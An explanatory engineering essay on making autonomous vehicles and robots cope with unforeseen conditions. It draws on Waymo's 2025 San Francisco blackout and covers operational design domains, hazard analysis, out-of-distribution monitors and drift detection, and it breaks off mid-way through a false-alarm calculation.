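# Designing autonomous systems to cope safely with changes nobody foresaw

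## What goes wrong when conditions change, and what a safe design must provide

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions for a time without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless cars, drones, delivery robots, crewless ships and some medical devices. Designers must make many assumptions about how and where such a system will run, such as how heavy the rain gets, whether the traffic lights work, and how soon a person answers a call for help. Engineers write down part of this as the operational design domain, the conditions (such as places, weather, speeds and traffic) in which they intend the system to work. An unforeseen change is a condition, in the surroundings or in the system itself, that the design did not provide for. A system that operates in the open for long enough will encounter one. Designing for such changes draws on safety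 engineering, machine learning, control theory and research on how people supervise machines.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Fortune reported, and traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. The robotaxi company Waymo had hundreds of driverless cars there. Waymo (2026) later gave its account of the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides in such cars.

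Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. This mostly worked that Saturday, when the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post Waymo published three days later. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from a person that it is safe to go and waits in place until somebody answers, which on an ordinary day happens promptly. This is called remote assistance, in which a distant person advises a system that continues to control itself.

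The first traffic lights failed at about noon, and for some hours Waymo saw no notable trouble at them. At about 3 PM it began calling cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM, the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions, in traffic that was already bad. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

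Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They logged 1,593 "stoppage events", the Commission's term for a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to go and retrieve it. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, puts the retrievals at 63 or more. (It also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which confuses stops with cars. The average was a little under two stops per car.)

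Waymo reasonably warned against reading all 1,593 events as failures at dark signals. Some came from congestion, other people's erratic driving or routine waits, such as at a crowded merge, and only an expert review of each event could determine whether the car had needed help. But the 96% figure doesn't account for how long the cars stood, so it would include a car that blocked a junction for half an hour and then drove away.

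*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) uses the city's records to supply some of the missing information. The agency found 42 separate reports of incidents with driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. First responders moved cars out of the way in at least four incidents, and Waymo knew of two of them. The agency concedes that its staff do not keep records for this purpose and that it cannot cleanly separate the harm caused by the cars from that caused by the power cut.

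Waymo has since made two relevant changes. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. Marking a region gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The company said it had set up the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now refining them to match the size of its fleet.

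Outside critics focused on how the fleet was managed. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and apparently not a software failure in the vehicles. He thought Waymo should have stopped the service as soon as the trouble began. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. He suspected that the industry manages its queues of requests badly and treats each car as independent when the cars form one system. Smith said he was speculating, but Waymo's later account of a backlog fits his guess about the queues.

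### Kinds of unforeseen change

A change is unforeseen in the engineering sense when the design makes no provision for it, whether or not somebody could have predicted it. Waymo called the power cut a "novel challenge", while Smith called the road conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable", and by this definition both can be right. Waymo had provided for dark traffic lights, but not for so many at once that requests arrived faster than people could answer them.

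An invented company illustrates the differences. It runs 200 small delivery vehicles, each driving 10 hours a day at up to 10 m/s (36 km/h), with five remote assistants to help them. Its designers planned for rain, so the vehicles cope with wet roads and puddles. One night the drains overflow and whole streets are under water. Like the power cut, this is a familiar kind of change in an unexpected amount. The designers knew there could be water on the road but misjudged, or never specified, how much. In a similar real case, Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that Waymo paused its San Francisco service during a storm in November 2026 because several cars could not get through flooded streets.

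New combinations of familiar conditions are harder to plan for. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio stranded dozens of Waymo cars, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Traffic jams and low batteries are each routine, but when a jam outlasts the cars' batteries, the stalled cars add to the jam. Rueß and Burton's *Safe AI* (2022) mentions a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that required four factors together: a white truck, a brightly lit sky behind it, and the truck's particular height and angle.

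Such combinations quickly become too numerous to list. If 20 conditions can each be present or absent, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. The delivery fleet drives a total of 2,000 hours a day, so it would need about 524 days to spend one hour in each, even if no combination repeated.

Finally, some events are of a kind nobody foresaw. Suppose that children discover that a strip of reflective tape across the road makes a delivery vehicle stop, and make a game of it. No threshold the designers set for rain or traffic will help. At best, the system will detect that something is wrong and do something harmless. A larger fleet meets such events sooner. A situation that comes up once in 2,000 hours of driving reaches one test vehicle about every 200 days, but reaches the whole fleet about once a day. Waymo has seen the same effect on real roads. The Star reported in *Waymo is growing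 faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) that as the company spread to 15 US cities, its cars kept running into situations they were not prepared for.

### Changes outside the system and faults inside it

All of these examples begin in the system's surroundings. A change can also begin inside the system, when a camera fails, a brake wears or a software update introduces an error. Rueß and Burton point out that safety engineers used to deal mostly with internal faults. They worked out how each part could fail and how the failure would spread. But an autonomous system in an open environment can do harm even when every part works. According to Waymo, the cars that blocked junctions in December were behaving as their designers intended.

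Distinguishing a change in the surroundings from an internal fault matters because they call for different responses. If a delivery vehicle's camera image turns pale and blurred, the cause may be fog, in which case every vehicle nearby should slow down, or dirt on the lens, in which case only that vehicle needs its lens cleaned. The distinction also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The slow answers were a change in the surroundings for a single Waymo car, but an internal fault for the company, which was the only party that could fix it.

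### Why conventional safety engineering falls short

Conventional methods assume a complete specification, software that behaves predictably, and a human who can take over. Learned components weaken all three assumptions. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote, such as the part of a car that detects pedestrians in camera images. Current safety standards, including DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for cars, call for engineers to specify correct behaviour in full and verify it before the system is used. But Rueß and Burton argue that people use learning precisely for tasks they cannot fully specify. The training examples then have to serve as the specification, and they provide little guidance on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data the model learned from. Testing also proves less,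 because a very small change to an image can alter a neural network's answer, so a passed test tells engineers little about similar cases. And a person often cannot take over in time. An automatic emergency brake, for example, has to act faster than a human can react.

Rueß and Burton describe their own text as sketchy and speculative in places, and they do not propose abandoning the older methods. One way to keep those methods is runtime assurance, in which a simple, checked part overrides a complex, unchecked one before the system leaves a safe region. Engineers can then apply them to the simple part. Rueß and Burton think this approach suits only a fairly small class of systems. The December failure involved too many requests for too few people, a problem engineers have long known how to calculate, and had little to do with learning.

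### What the design must provide

The power cut suggests that a design needs four things, starting with detection. Each car recognised the dark traffic light in front of it, but Waymo had no quick warning that requests were piling up across the fleet. A runtime monitor checks, during operation, whether the conditions the design relies on still hold. Waymo's new alert is a simple runtime monitor that tracks the company's request queue instead of the road.

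A system that has detected a change may need to adapt, which means changing its own settings, model, plan or structure while it runs. Waymo's cars adapt modestly when a person marks a blackout region, by asking for confirmation less often inside it. Adaptation needs bounds because every confirmation a car skips is a check that nobody makes. In *Adaptation to the Unforeseen*, Vassev and Hinchey argue that no human can build a system that adapts to everything unforeseen. They conclude that designers should fix a range of permitted adaptation, with safety properties that must hold throughout and human control over any step beyond it. They add that engineers cannot model-check unforeseen behaviour, which would mean proving it safe by exhaustively searching a formal model. For the delivery fleet, a sensible bound might let a vehicle lower its own speed limit below 10 m/s but never raise it.

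When adaptation within the bounds is not enough, the system needs a fallback, the action it takes when it can no longer rely on normal operation. The waiting cars' fallback was to stand still. That is often wise, but a car standing in a junction can block an ambulance. A degraded mode gives the system more options. It is a planned way of operating with reduced speed, function or independence, such as creeping to the kerb and parking. Vehicle engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, usually stopped, state that a vehicle tries to reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Smith has pressed for years for a minimum standard for that term, so that merely pausing in a live traffic lane would not qualify.

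The design also needs a person who can understand the situation and help. A supervisor is anyone responsible for watching, advising or taking over from the system, on board or remotely. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) quotes California regulations that define an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". The December cars met that definition but still depended on people, who fell behind because requests with a common cause arrive together. A system's usability is how well supervisors can understand and direct it with the time and attention they have. Usability depends a good deal on explanation, which is an account of a particular decision or state for a particular person and purpose.

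Police and firefighters, who become supervisors without choosing to, also need usable systems. Since April 2026, California has required autonomous vehicle companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to Zhou (2026) in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials also need manual overrides that work. After the July gridlock, San Francisco's mayor cited reports that the overrides meant for public safety staff had not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

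### What an assessor must know before release

An assessor, who may be a regulator, an insurer or an independent engineer, has to judge before anything goes wrong whether the system's detection, bounds, degraded modes and human help will be good enough. Supervisors, by contrast, need to know what the system is doing now. Assessability is how well an assessor can establish, from evidence, what the system will do and where it stops being safe. Interpretability, the degree to which a person can follow how a model turns inputs into outputs, improves assessability, but much of the evidence concerns staffing and procedures rather than models. Developers usually bring this evidence together in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

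California's regulators have begun to ask for some of this. A manufacturer must state the operational design domain when it applies to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which judges safety on the road. The Public Utilities Commission reviews a plan for passenger safety. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff asked Waymo in May 2026 for its procedures during operational disruptions. Staff approved a larger service area in August, after Waymo described them. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and pointed to the December power cut. Staff ruled the objection outside their authority, partly because the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for road safety.

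Others want companies to provide proof rather than descriptions. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that after robotaxis mishandled a blackout, regulators should demand evidence of how they would handle an earthquake. SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that companies test with city agencies, in tabletop exercises and on the road, with stricter requirements as fleets grow. Some of the most useful evidence is simple, such as the ratio of remote operators to cars, which SFCTA reports Waymo declined to give at a city hearing in March 2026. The delivery fleet has one assistant for every 40 vehicles. An assessor who also knew how often a vehicle requests help and how long an answer takes could calculate by hand how large a disturbance the team can handle.

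## Listing the conditions the design relies on

The delivery company has to list the conditions its vehicles depend on before it can check any of them on the road. Standards bodies largely agree on what an operational design domain should cover, so part of this work is routine, but finding the assumptions nobody thought to state is harder.

### From a condition to a measurable limit

The British scheme *PAS 1883:2020* (Khastgir, 2020) sorts the conditions into three groups. Scenery covers fixed features such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, light and radio connectivity, and dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle's own speed. The scheme fed into the international standard ISO 34503, and *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025) is now a guide to applying that standard. For each attribute, the company enters a yes or no (asphalt yes, gravel no) or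 a range.

A range helps only if somebody can measure whether the vehicle is inside it. Khastgir therefore asks for rainfall in millimetres per hour, along with the period and area the figure covers, because rain can change within seconds and tens of metres. The suggested bands are 2.5 to 7.6 mm/h for moderate rain and up to 50 mm/h for heavy rain. A rain gauge on one street can record a cloudburst well above a 7.6 mm/h limit while the radar average for the surrounding square, several kilometres wide, stays below it.

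Even the published examples are sometimes imprecise. The domain for a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park limits rain to 10 mm/h and wind to 15 m/s, which engineers can check. But its checklist permits standing water in "small depths only", which is too vague to program a check for, and the prose version of the same domain doesn't mention depth at all.

Some limits have to be calculated. The grip a vehicle needs, for example, depends on its speed and how far ahead it can detect obstacles. Suppose a delivery vehicle reliably detects a person 20 m ahead and takes 0.5 s to start braking. At 10 m/s it covers 5 m in that time, which leaves 15 m to stop in. On a level road it needs a deceleration of v²/2d = 10²/(2 × 15), or about 3.3 m/s². Dividing by gravity (9.8 m/s²) gives a minimum friction coefficient of 0.34. Dry asphalt offers roughly 0.7 and ice about 0.1. At 5 m/s the minimum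 is only 0.07, so a vehicle that slows down can cope with far worse roads. Khastgir allows for such links between attributes and gives the example of a vehicle that may travel at 70 mph in the dry but only 40 mph in rain.

Software can enforce the ranges once they exist. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) presents a template in which a lane width must lie between 2.7 and 3.2 m, and the program rejects any other value. Some entries, such as which side of the road traffic uses, have no default, so an engineer has to fill them in. The template catches careless errors and lets testers check whether a scenario falls inside the domain, but it can't establish whether 2.7 m was the right limit.

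### What the list cannot contain

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) separates the design domain from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions vehicles are likely to meet where the company sends them. The standard recognizes that in practice no design domain will cover the whole target domain, so it calls for an objective boundary to the design domain and a fallback when a vehicle crosses it. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) likewise calls it unrealistic to assume that a system always stays inside its intended context, and its safety process includes a separate phase for operation outside that context.

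The company still has to decide how to treat conditions it never listed. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) summarises two conventions from ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle testing. A restrictive definition excludes anything unlisted, and a permissive one includes it. Engineers can choose between them for the whole domain or for each attribute. A restrictive definition is better for an assessor because the developer has to justify every condition it adds. But the definition alone doesn't protect anyone. It would exclude the children's reflective tape, but the vehicle would still drive up to the tape because it has no check for it.

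These lists also describe the surroundings of only one vehicle. Khastgir excludes the human driver or dispatcher from the definition, so a list that follows the scheme need not mention whether anyone is free to answer a request. In a blackout, every car could be within its stated domain while the fleet as a whole had more requests than people free to answer them.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, point out that an operational design domain describes where a system may operate but not what it must demonstrably do there. They derive 21 behavioural competencies to fill the gap. For example, an entry that permits driving where traffic lights are out does not specify whether a vehicle should wait in the junction or pull over.

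### Hazards that need no fault

ISO 21448 covers harm that a system can cause when all its parts are working. It defines "safety of the intended functionality" as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies (ISO, 2022). The specification can be insufficient, for example if nobody decided what a vehicle should do at a flooded junction. Performance can also be insufficient, for example if the camera cannot pick out a dark coat at night.

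The analysis starts from the specification and the design domain and looks for triggering conditions, which ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes as specific conditions in a driving scenario that set off a possibly hazardous reaction. For the delivery vehicle, engineers might first describe one use, such as turning into a side street while people cross. They ask what harm the vehicle could do there with nothing broken, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian. They then search for triggers, such as a low sun straight ahead over a wet road, which could blind the camera. They change the design, perhaps by adding radar or by ruling such streets out at that hour. Finally, they test the changed vehicle against the triggers they found, and then in varied driving to look for others.

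Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain that the standard sorts scenarios within the design domain into four areas, by whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous. The aim is to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Analysis works well on the known ones, but the number of unknown ones falls only as testing uncovers them, and nobody can directly count those that remain.

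The method handles the limits of sensors and perception well. It is weaker when the boundary of the domain is wrong, because the four areas lie inside the domain. ISO (2022) also excluded abuse of a feature from the standard's scope, which arguably covers the children with the tape. Patel and colleagues, who reviewed 51 papers, note that engineers lack standard conditions for specifying the intended function and have to keep adjusting it as they learn how the system runs in practice. One approach they describe builds test scenarios by combining parameters, but experts still have to choose the parameters, so the scenarios will leave out tape if no expert thinks of it.

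### Mistaken beliefs behind unsafe commands

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington State that installed an anti-theft device to disable any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's movement triggered the devices, and the cars were stuck on board until enough tow trucks arrived. The devices had all worked, but the designers had assumed that a car moving with its engine off was being stolen.

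System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such assumptions. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. In the delivery fleet, an operations manager directs the assistants, the assistants advise the vehicles' driving software, and the software controls the brakes and steering.

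The third step takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas give four ways, and hold that there are no others. Consider an assistant's permission to a vehicle waiting at a junction:

- The assistant never sends it, and the vehicle goes on blocking the junction.
- The assistant sends it while an ambulance is approaching.
- It arrives too late, after the gap in traffic has closed.
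- It stays valid too long, and the vehicle acts on it after a cyclist has moved into the way.

In the last step, analysts ask why each of these might happen. Equipment can break or a rule can be wrong, but often a controller acts on a mistaken belief (for software, a stored value that doesn't match the world). Leveson and Thomas trace such beliefs to feedback that is wrong, late, misread or ignored, that never arrives, or that the design never included. An assistant watching video that is 3 s old may believe a crossing is clear when a cyclist riding at 5 m/s has since travelled 15 m. A manager who can't see the request queue may believe all is well. Showing the video's age would help the assistant, and an alert like the one Waymo added would help the manager.

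*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) adds errors in procedures and documentation to the causes that analysts should check for human operators. It lists confirmation mechanisms among the possible remedies. Waymo's backlog came from confirmations of this kind, so analysts should add each remedy to the control structure and analyze the structure again.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. They helped develop and promote the method, and their main evidence for this claim is presentations at MIT's own workshops. Few independent comparisons exist. *Systems theoretic accident model and process (STAMP)*, a review of 121 documents on the accident model behind STPA and the methods built on it, found that only about 7% of the documents (eight or nine) compared those methods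 with alternatives. Practice may at least become more uniform now that SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) sets out the steps and expected deliverables.

ICAO's *STPA* (2024), guidance from the United Nations' aviation agency, supports the method but notes that it does not quantify risk and struggles to model how front-line workers adapt to conditions. The lack of numbers matters most for the delivery company, because STPA would show that late answers are dangerous but not how many requests make them late. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to software that learns by trial and error, systematically disturbing the software's inputs to find where it fails, but notes that this may still miss rare cases. The company would benefit from using both ISO 21448, for what its vehicles perceive, and STPA, for the information that people and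 software exchange.

### The delivery fleet's register

The company keeps a register of six of the assumptions it found. In slow mode, a vehicle drives at no more than 5 m/s. Parking means reaching a legal space at the kerb and staying there.

| Assumption | Sign that it has failed | Delay before this shows | Mode to enter | Whole fleet at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road grip: friction of at least 0.34 at 10 m/s | Wheels slip under braking | Until the next firm braking | Slow | Yes, in frost |
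| Clean sensors: a person is detectable at 20 m | Mapped posts come into view late | Up to 1 minute, until the next post | Slow, then park for cleaning | No, but fog gives the same sign and affects many vehicles |
| Working traffic signals | A light is dark or flashing | About 1 s for the vehicle, minutes for the company to see a pattern | Four-way stop; park if many lights are out | Yes, in a power cut |
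| Radio link: a message every second | Two messages in a row are missing | 2 s, or 20 m at full speed | Park without help | Yes, if the network fails |
| Accurate map | Kerbs or lane markings don't match | Until a vehicle reaches the spot, perhaps days | Stop short and request help | Only after a faulty map update |
| Assistants free to answer within 30 s | The oldest request has waited 30 s | 30 s | Park before the next junction; start no new trips | Yes, whenever requests share a cause |

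The delays deserve as much attention as the signs. A vehicle may detect ice only during an emergency stop, when it is too late to help. The company therefore needs an earlier, indirect sign, such as a wet road near freezing point or a slip that another vehicle has just reported. Noticing a queue of requests within 30 seconds is quick, but clearing the queue can take much longer. If each request takes an assistant one minute to answer, five assistants can answer five requests a minute, so when 100 vehicles ask at once, the last gets its answer after 20 minutes.

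The assumptions in different rows can also fail together. A power cut can break the assumptions about the signals and the assistants at the same time, as in San Francisco, and also the one about the radio link once the batteries at the phone masts run out. If each of these three assumptions failed independently in one hour out of 1,000, all three would fail together in one hour out of a billion. With a shared cause, the figure could be close to one in 1,000. The map row has a related weakness, because its mode includes a request for help, which needs both the radio link and a free assistant. The company should add a way to park without either.

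*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle that needs a remote operator's help to get through roadworks. If the connection degrades halfway, the operator loses control while the automation is outside its own operational design domain, so neither can be relied on to bring the vehicle to a proper stop. In earlier simulations, several of the same researchers found that braking in a straight line could be unsafe on an urban road with another vehicle behind. Since nobody can guarantee the radio link, Brettin, Salem and colleagues propose defining the teleoperation domain by the vehicle's ability to reach a minimal risk condition using a dedicated onboard system.

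### A narrow domain or a wide one

The company could set its rain limit at 2.5 or 7.6 mm/h. If rain exceeds 2.5 mm/h in 3% of driving hours and 7.6 mm/h in 0.5%, an average of 60 of the fleet's 2,000 daily vehicle-hours would fall outside the narrow domain and 10 outside the wide one.

The narrow domain is easier to assess. Skoglund and colleagues argue that a well-defined domain can substantially reduce the physical testing a system needs. Every yes-or-no condition that the company leaves out also halves the number of combinations. But leaving the domain is risky too, because the vehicle has to find somewhere to stop, and rain tends to reach a whole town at once. With the lower limit, up to 200 vehicles would more often be looking for kerb space in the same few minutes. The wide domain avoids most of those exits, but the company would need evidence that the vehicles can see and brake in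 heavier rain, including in the dark and in traffic.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest designing for a somewhat wider range of conditions than the company expects, as a safety margin. They warn that a system may have trouble detecting the edge of its domain, and that validating a domain is still an open research problem. Khastgir expects developers to widen the domain gradually. For the delivery fleet, it would be sensible to start with narrow limits on conditions where a single vehicle can leave the domain and park harmlessly, and to focus early testing on conditions such as rain, which would otherwise make all 200 vehicles pull over at once.

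## Detecting that conditions have changed

The delivery company's register pairs each assumption with a sign that it has failed. The company needs runtime monitors to detect those signs during deliveries. A monitor can easily detect a missing radio message, but it needs a statistical test to detect that a camera image is unlike anything in the training data. Any such test will miss some changes and raise some false alarms.

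A learned component can also fail well inside the operational design domain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic sign detector in a car built for Europe. Chinese signs are outside the car's design domain, but the detector may also miss European signs, which are inside it. It may never learn a rare sign that appears in only a few training images, or it may miss a sign because of the settings its developers chose for training. A check on the car's location would show that it had left Europe, but not which European signs the detector had failed to learn.

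### Direct checks

The simplest monitor compares a measurement with a limit. At 10 m/s a delivery vehicle needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.34. Any estimate of friction is uncertain, so the monitor should leave a margin and raise an alarm when

μ − 2σ < 0.34

where μ is the estimate and σ is its standard error. An estimate of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.05 gives 0.30, so the vehicle should slow down even though the estimate itself is above the limit. At 5 m/s, where the minimum is 0.07, the same estimate passes easily.

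Engineers can read and test a rule like this, so direct checks are the best choice wherever they are possible. But these checks cover only the assumptions that somebody has listed, and they work only if the vehicle can measure the relevant quantity in time. When it has to rely on an indirect sign, such as a wet road near freezing point, it will slow down on many roads that are not slippery.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

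For out-of-distribution inputs there is usually no single quantity to measure, so engineers compute a score from the learned model itself. A model that sorts images into classes first produces a raw number z_i for each class. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive values that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

A basic monitor treats the largest p_i as the model's confidence and raises an alarm when it drops below a threshold. Suppose the classes are pedestrian, vehicle and empty road, and an image produces the raw numbers 5, 1 and 0. The confidence that it shows a pedestrian is 0.976. A second, stranger image produces 1, −3 and −4. Each number is four lower, so the evidence for every class is weaker, but the confidence is still 0.976 because softmax depends only on the differences between the numbers.

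The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

E = −log Σ_j e^(z_j)

The energy is −5.02 for the ordinary image and −1.02 for the strange one. Higher energy suggests a less familiar input, so an alarm threshold of −3 would separate the two. But neural networks sometimes produce large raw numbers for strange images too, and the threshold would miss those images.

Another approach measures how far an image lies from the training images. Inside the network, each image becomes a list of numbers called features. If f is the list for the new image, m is the average list for the training images, and C is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, then the Mahalanobis distance is

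D = √((f − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − m))

This measures distance in units of normal variation. If one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another, unrelated feature has a standard deviation of 0.5, a departure of 2 units counts as a distance of 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The method depends on which features the network has learned. If thin strips on the road never mattered in training, the children's reflective tape may barely change the features, and the image will be measured as close to ordinary pictures of empty road.

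### Disagreement between sensors and models

A vehicle can also compare two sources that should agree. Suppose a pedestrian is 20 m away according to the camera, with a standard error of 1 m, and 14 m away according to the radar, with a standard error of 0.5 m. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.1 m. The 6 m gap is more than five times that, so one of the sensors is almost certainly wrong. The vehicle can't tell which from this comparison alone, so it should assume the shorter distance until it has more evidence.

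Engineers also compare the outputs of several models trained separately for the same task. If five models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 that a shape is a pedestrian, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. This wide spread suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify such an image. If all five models gave about 0.6, the average would be the same, but the close agreement would suggest that the image itself is ambiguous.

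*Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version for rescue drones that needs less computation. A single model makes several predictions about one image, each with a random part of the network switched off, and the variation between predictions measures its uncertainty. When the variation rises, the drone asks a person to confirm what it has found before acting. The design had yet to be fully implemented, so the paper offers no evidence of how often the drones would ask at the right moment.

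Abraham and colleagues also recount the fatal crash of an Uber test car in March 2018. The car detected a woman six seconds before hitting her and classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, predicting a different path each time. Only 1.3 seconds before impact did it determine that emergency braking was needed. Uber had not enabled emergency braking in those circumstances, and the system had no way to alert the driver. The changing labels were a sign of trouble, and a simple monitor could count how often an object's label changes and slow the car after the second change. Hand-written rules like this about a model's outputs are called model assertions. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of the field, cites them among other methods.

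Disagreement among models or sensors is stronger evidence that conditions have changed than agreement is that they haven't. Five models trained on the same images can all make the same mistake, and thick fog can degrade a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

### Gradual drift

A lens that collects dirt over several days may never produce one alarming image. To detect slow changes, engineers add up small deviations over time. The standard method is the cumulative sum:

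S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the latest deviation, k is an allowance for normal variation, and the monitor raises an alarm when the running sum S_t reaches h. For the delivery vehicle, x_t could be how many metres later than usual it detects a mapped post. With k = 0.5 m, readings of 1.2, 0.4 and 1.6 m move the sum from 0 to 0.7, then 0.6, then 1.7 m. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long run of good readings can't offset later bad ones and hide a decline.

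Suppose that with a clean lens the deviations average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 m, and that dirt raises the average to 1 m. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, a monitor with h = 5 raises an alarm after about 10 posts on average. A rule that raised an alarm whenever a single deviation reached 3 m would take about 44 posts. It would also raise slightly more false alarms with a clean lens, about one every 740 posts compared with one every 930.

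But if each vehicle passes one post a minute, the fleet passes 120,000 posts a day, and one false alarm per 930 posts means about 130 false alarms a day. Raising h to 10 reduces this to about one a day but increases the average delay from 10 minutes to 20. The longer delay is acceptable only if the vehicles normally detect people from well beyond the required 20 m.

A decline smaller than k can go unnoticed for a very long time, since the sum tends to fall back to zero. Recalculating what is usual every week also hides a slow decline, because each week's slightly dirtier lens becomes the new standard. The company should keep a fixed reference from when the lens was clean.

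In covariate shift, a common form of drift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but the right answer y for a given input x, described by p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues' examples include night-time use of a model trained on daytime images, a sensor mounting that starts to vibrate, and a software module that uses Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. In other cases, the right answer changes but the inputs look the same. If a town turns some parking spaces into loading bays without repainting them, a monitor that examines only camera images won't detect the change. The company would learn of it from parking fines or assistants' corrections, so it should monitor those too.

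### What conformal methods guarantee

All these monitors need a threshold, and the company usually has to set it using familiar data because it has no examples of changes nobody has foreseen. Conformal methods set the threshold in a way that limits the false-alarm rate. The company sets aside n familiar images for calibration and computes a score for each, with higher scores meaning less familiar. For a new image, it calculates

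p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate it is willing to accept. With 999 calibration images and α = 0.01, the monitor raises an alarm when no more than nine of them score as high as the new image.

The guarantee requires the new image and the calibration images to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so its chance of being in the top ten is at most 1%. This holds however good or bad the model is.

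A guarantee that a monitor will raise false alarms on at most 1% of images does not ensure that it will detect real changes. A monitor that gave every image a random score would meet the guarantee but detect only about 1% of real changes. The 1% is also an average across all conditions. If a tenth of the images come from night driving, the monitor could raise false alarms on 0.2% of daytime images and 8.2% of night-time ones and still meet its target.

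A change in conditions breaks exchangeability. If the company calibrates in summer and drives in winter, the false-alarm rate may rise well above 1%. This is partly useful for a monitor, because the extra alarms reveal that something has changed. It is a more serious problem when engineers use conformal methods to produce a set of possible labels that contains the right one at least 99% of the time, because the guarantee fails when the vehicle most needs it. Under covariate shift, engineers can restore the guarantee by weighting each calibration image by p_new(x)/p_old(x), which is how many times as common such images have become. But they have to estimate that ratio, and the weighting doesn't help with images that never occurred under the old conditions.

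Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 999 frames from one street contain much less information than 999 images from different streets and days. The delivery fleet would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, which requires at least 99,999 calibration images because p can never be lower than 1/(n + 1).

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a fleet of 200 vehicles operates 10 hours a day and each vehicle runs one check a second, for a total of 7.2 million checks a day. Suppose also that 1 check in 100,000 meets a real change, and that the monitor detects 95% of those changes and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other checks. Each day, the monitor would then raise about 68 true alarms, from 72 real changes, and about 7,200 false ones.

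The share of alarms that are real follows from Bayes' rule. If π is the proportion of checks that meet a real change, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then

P(real | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

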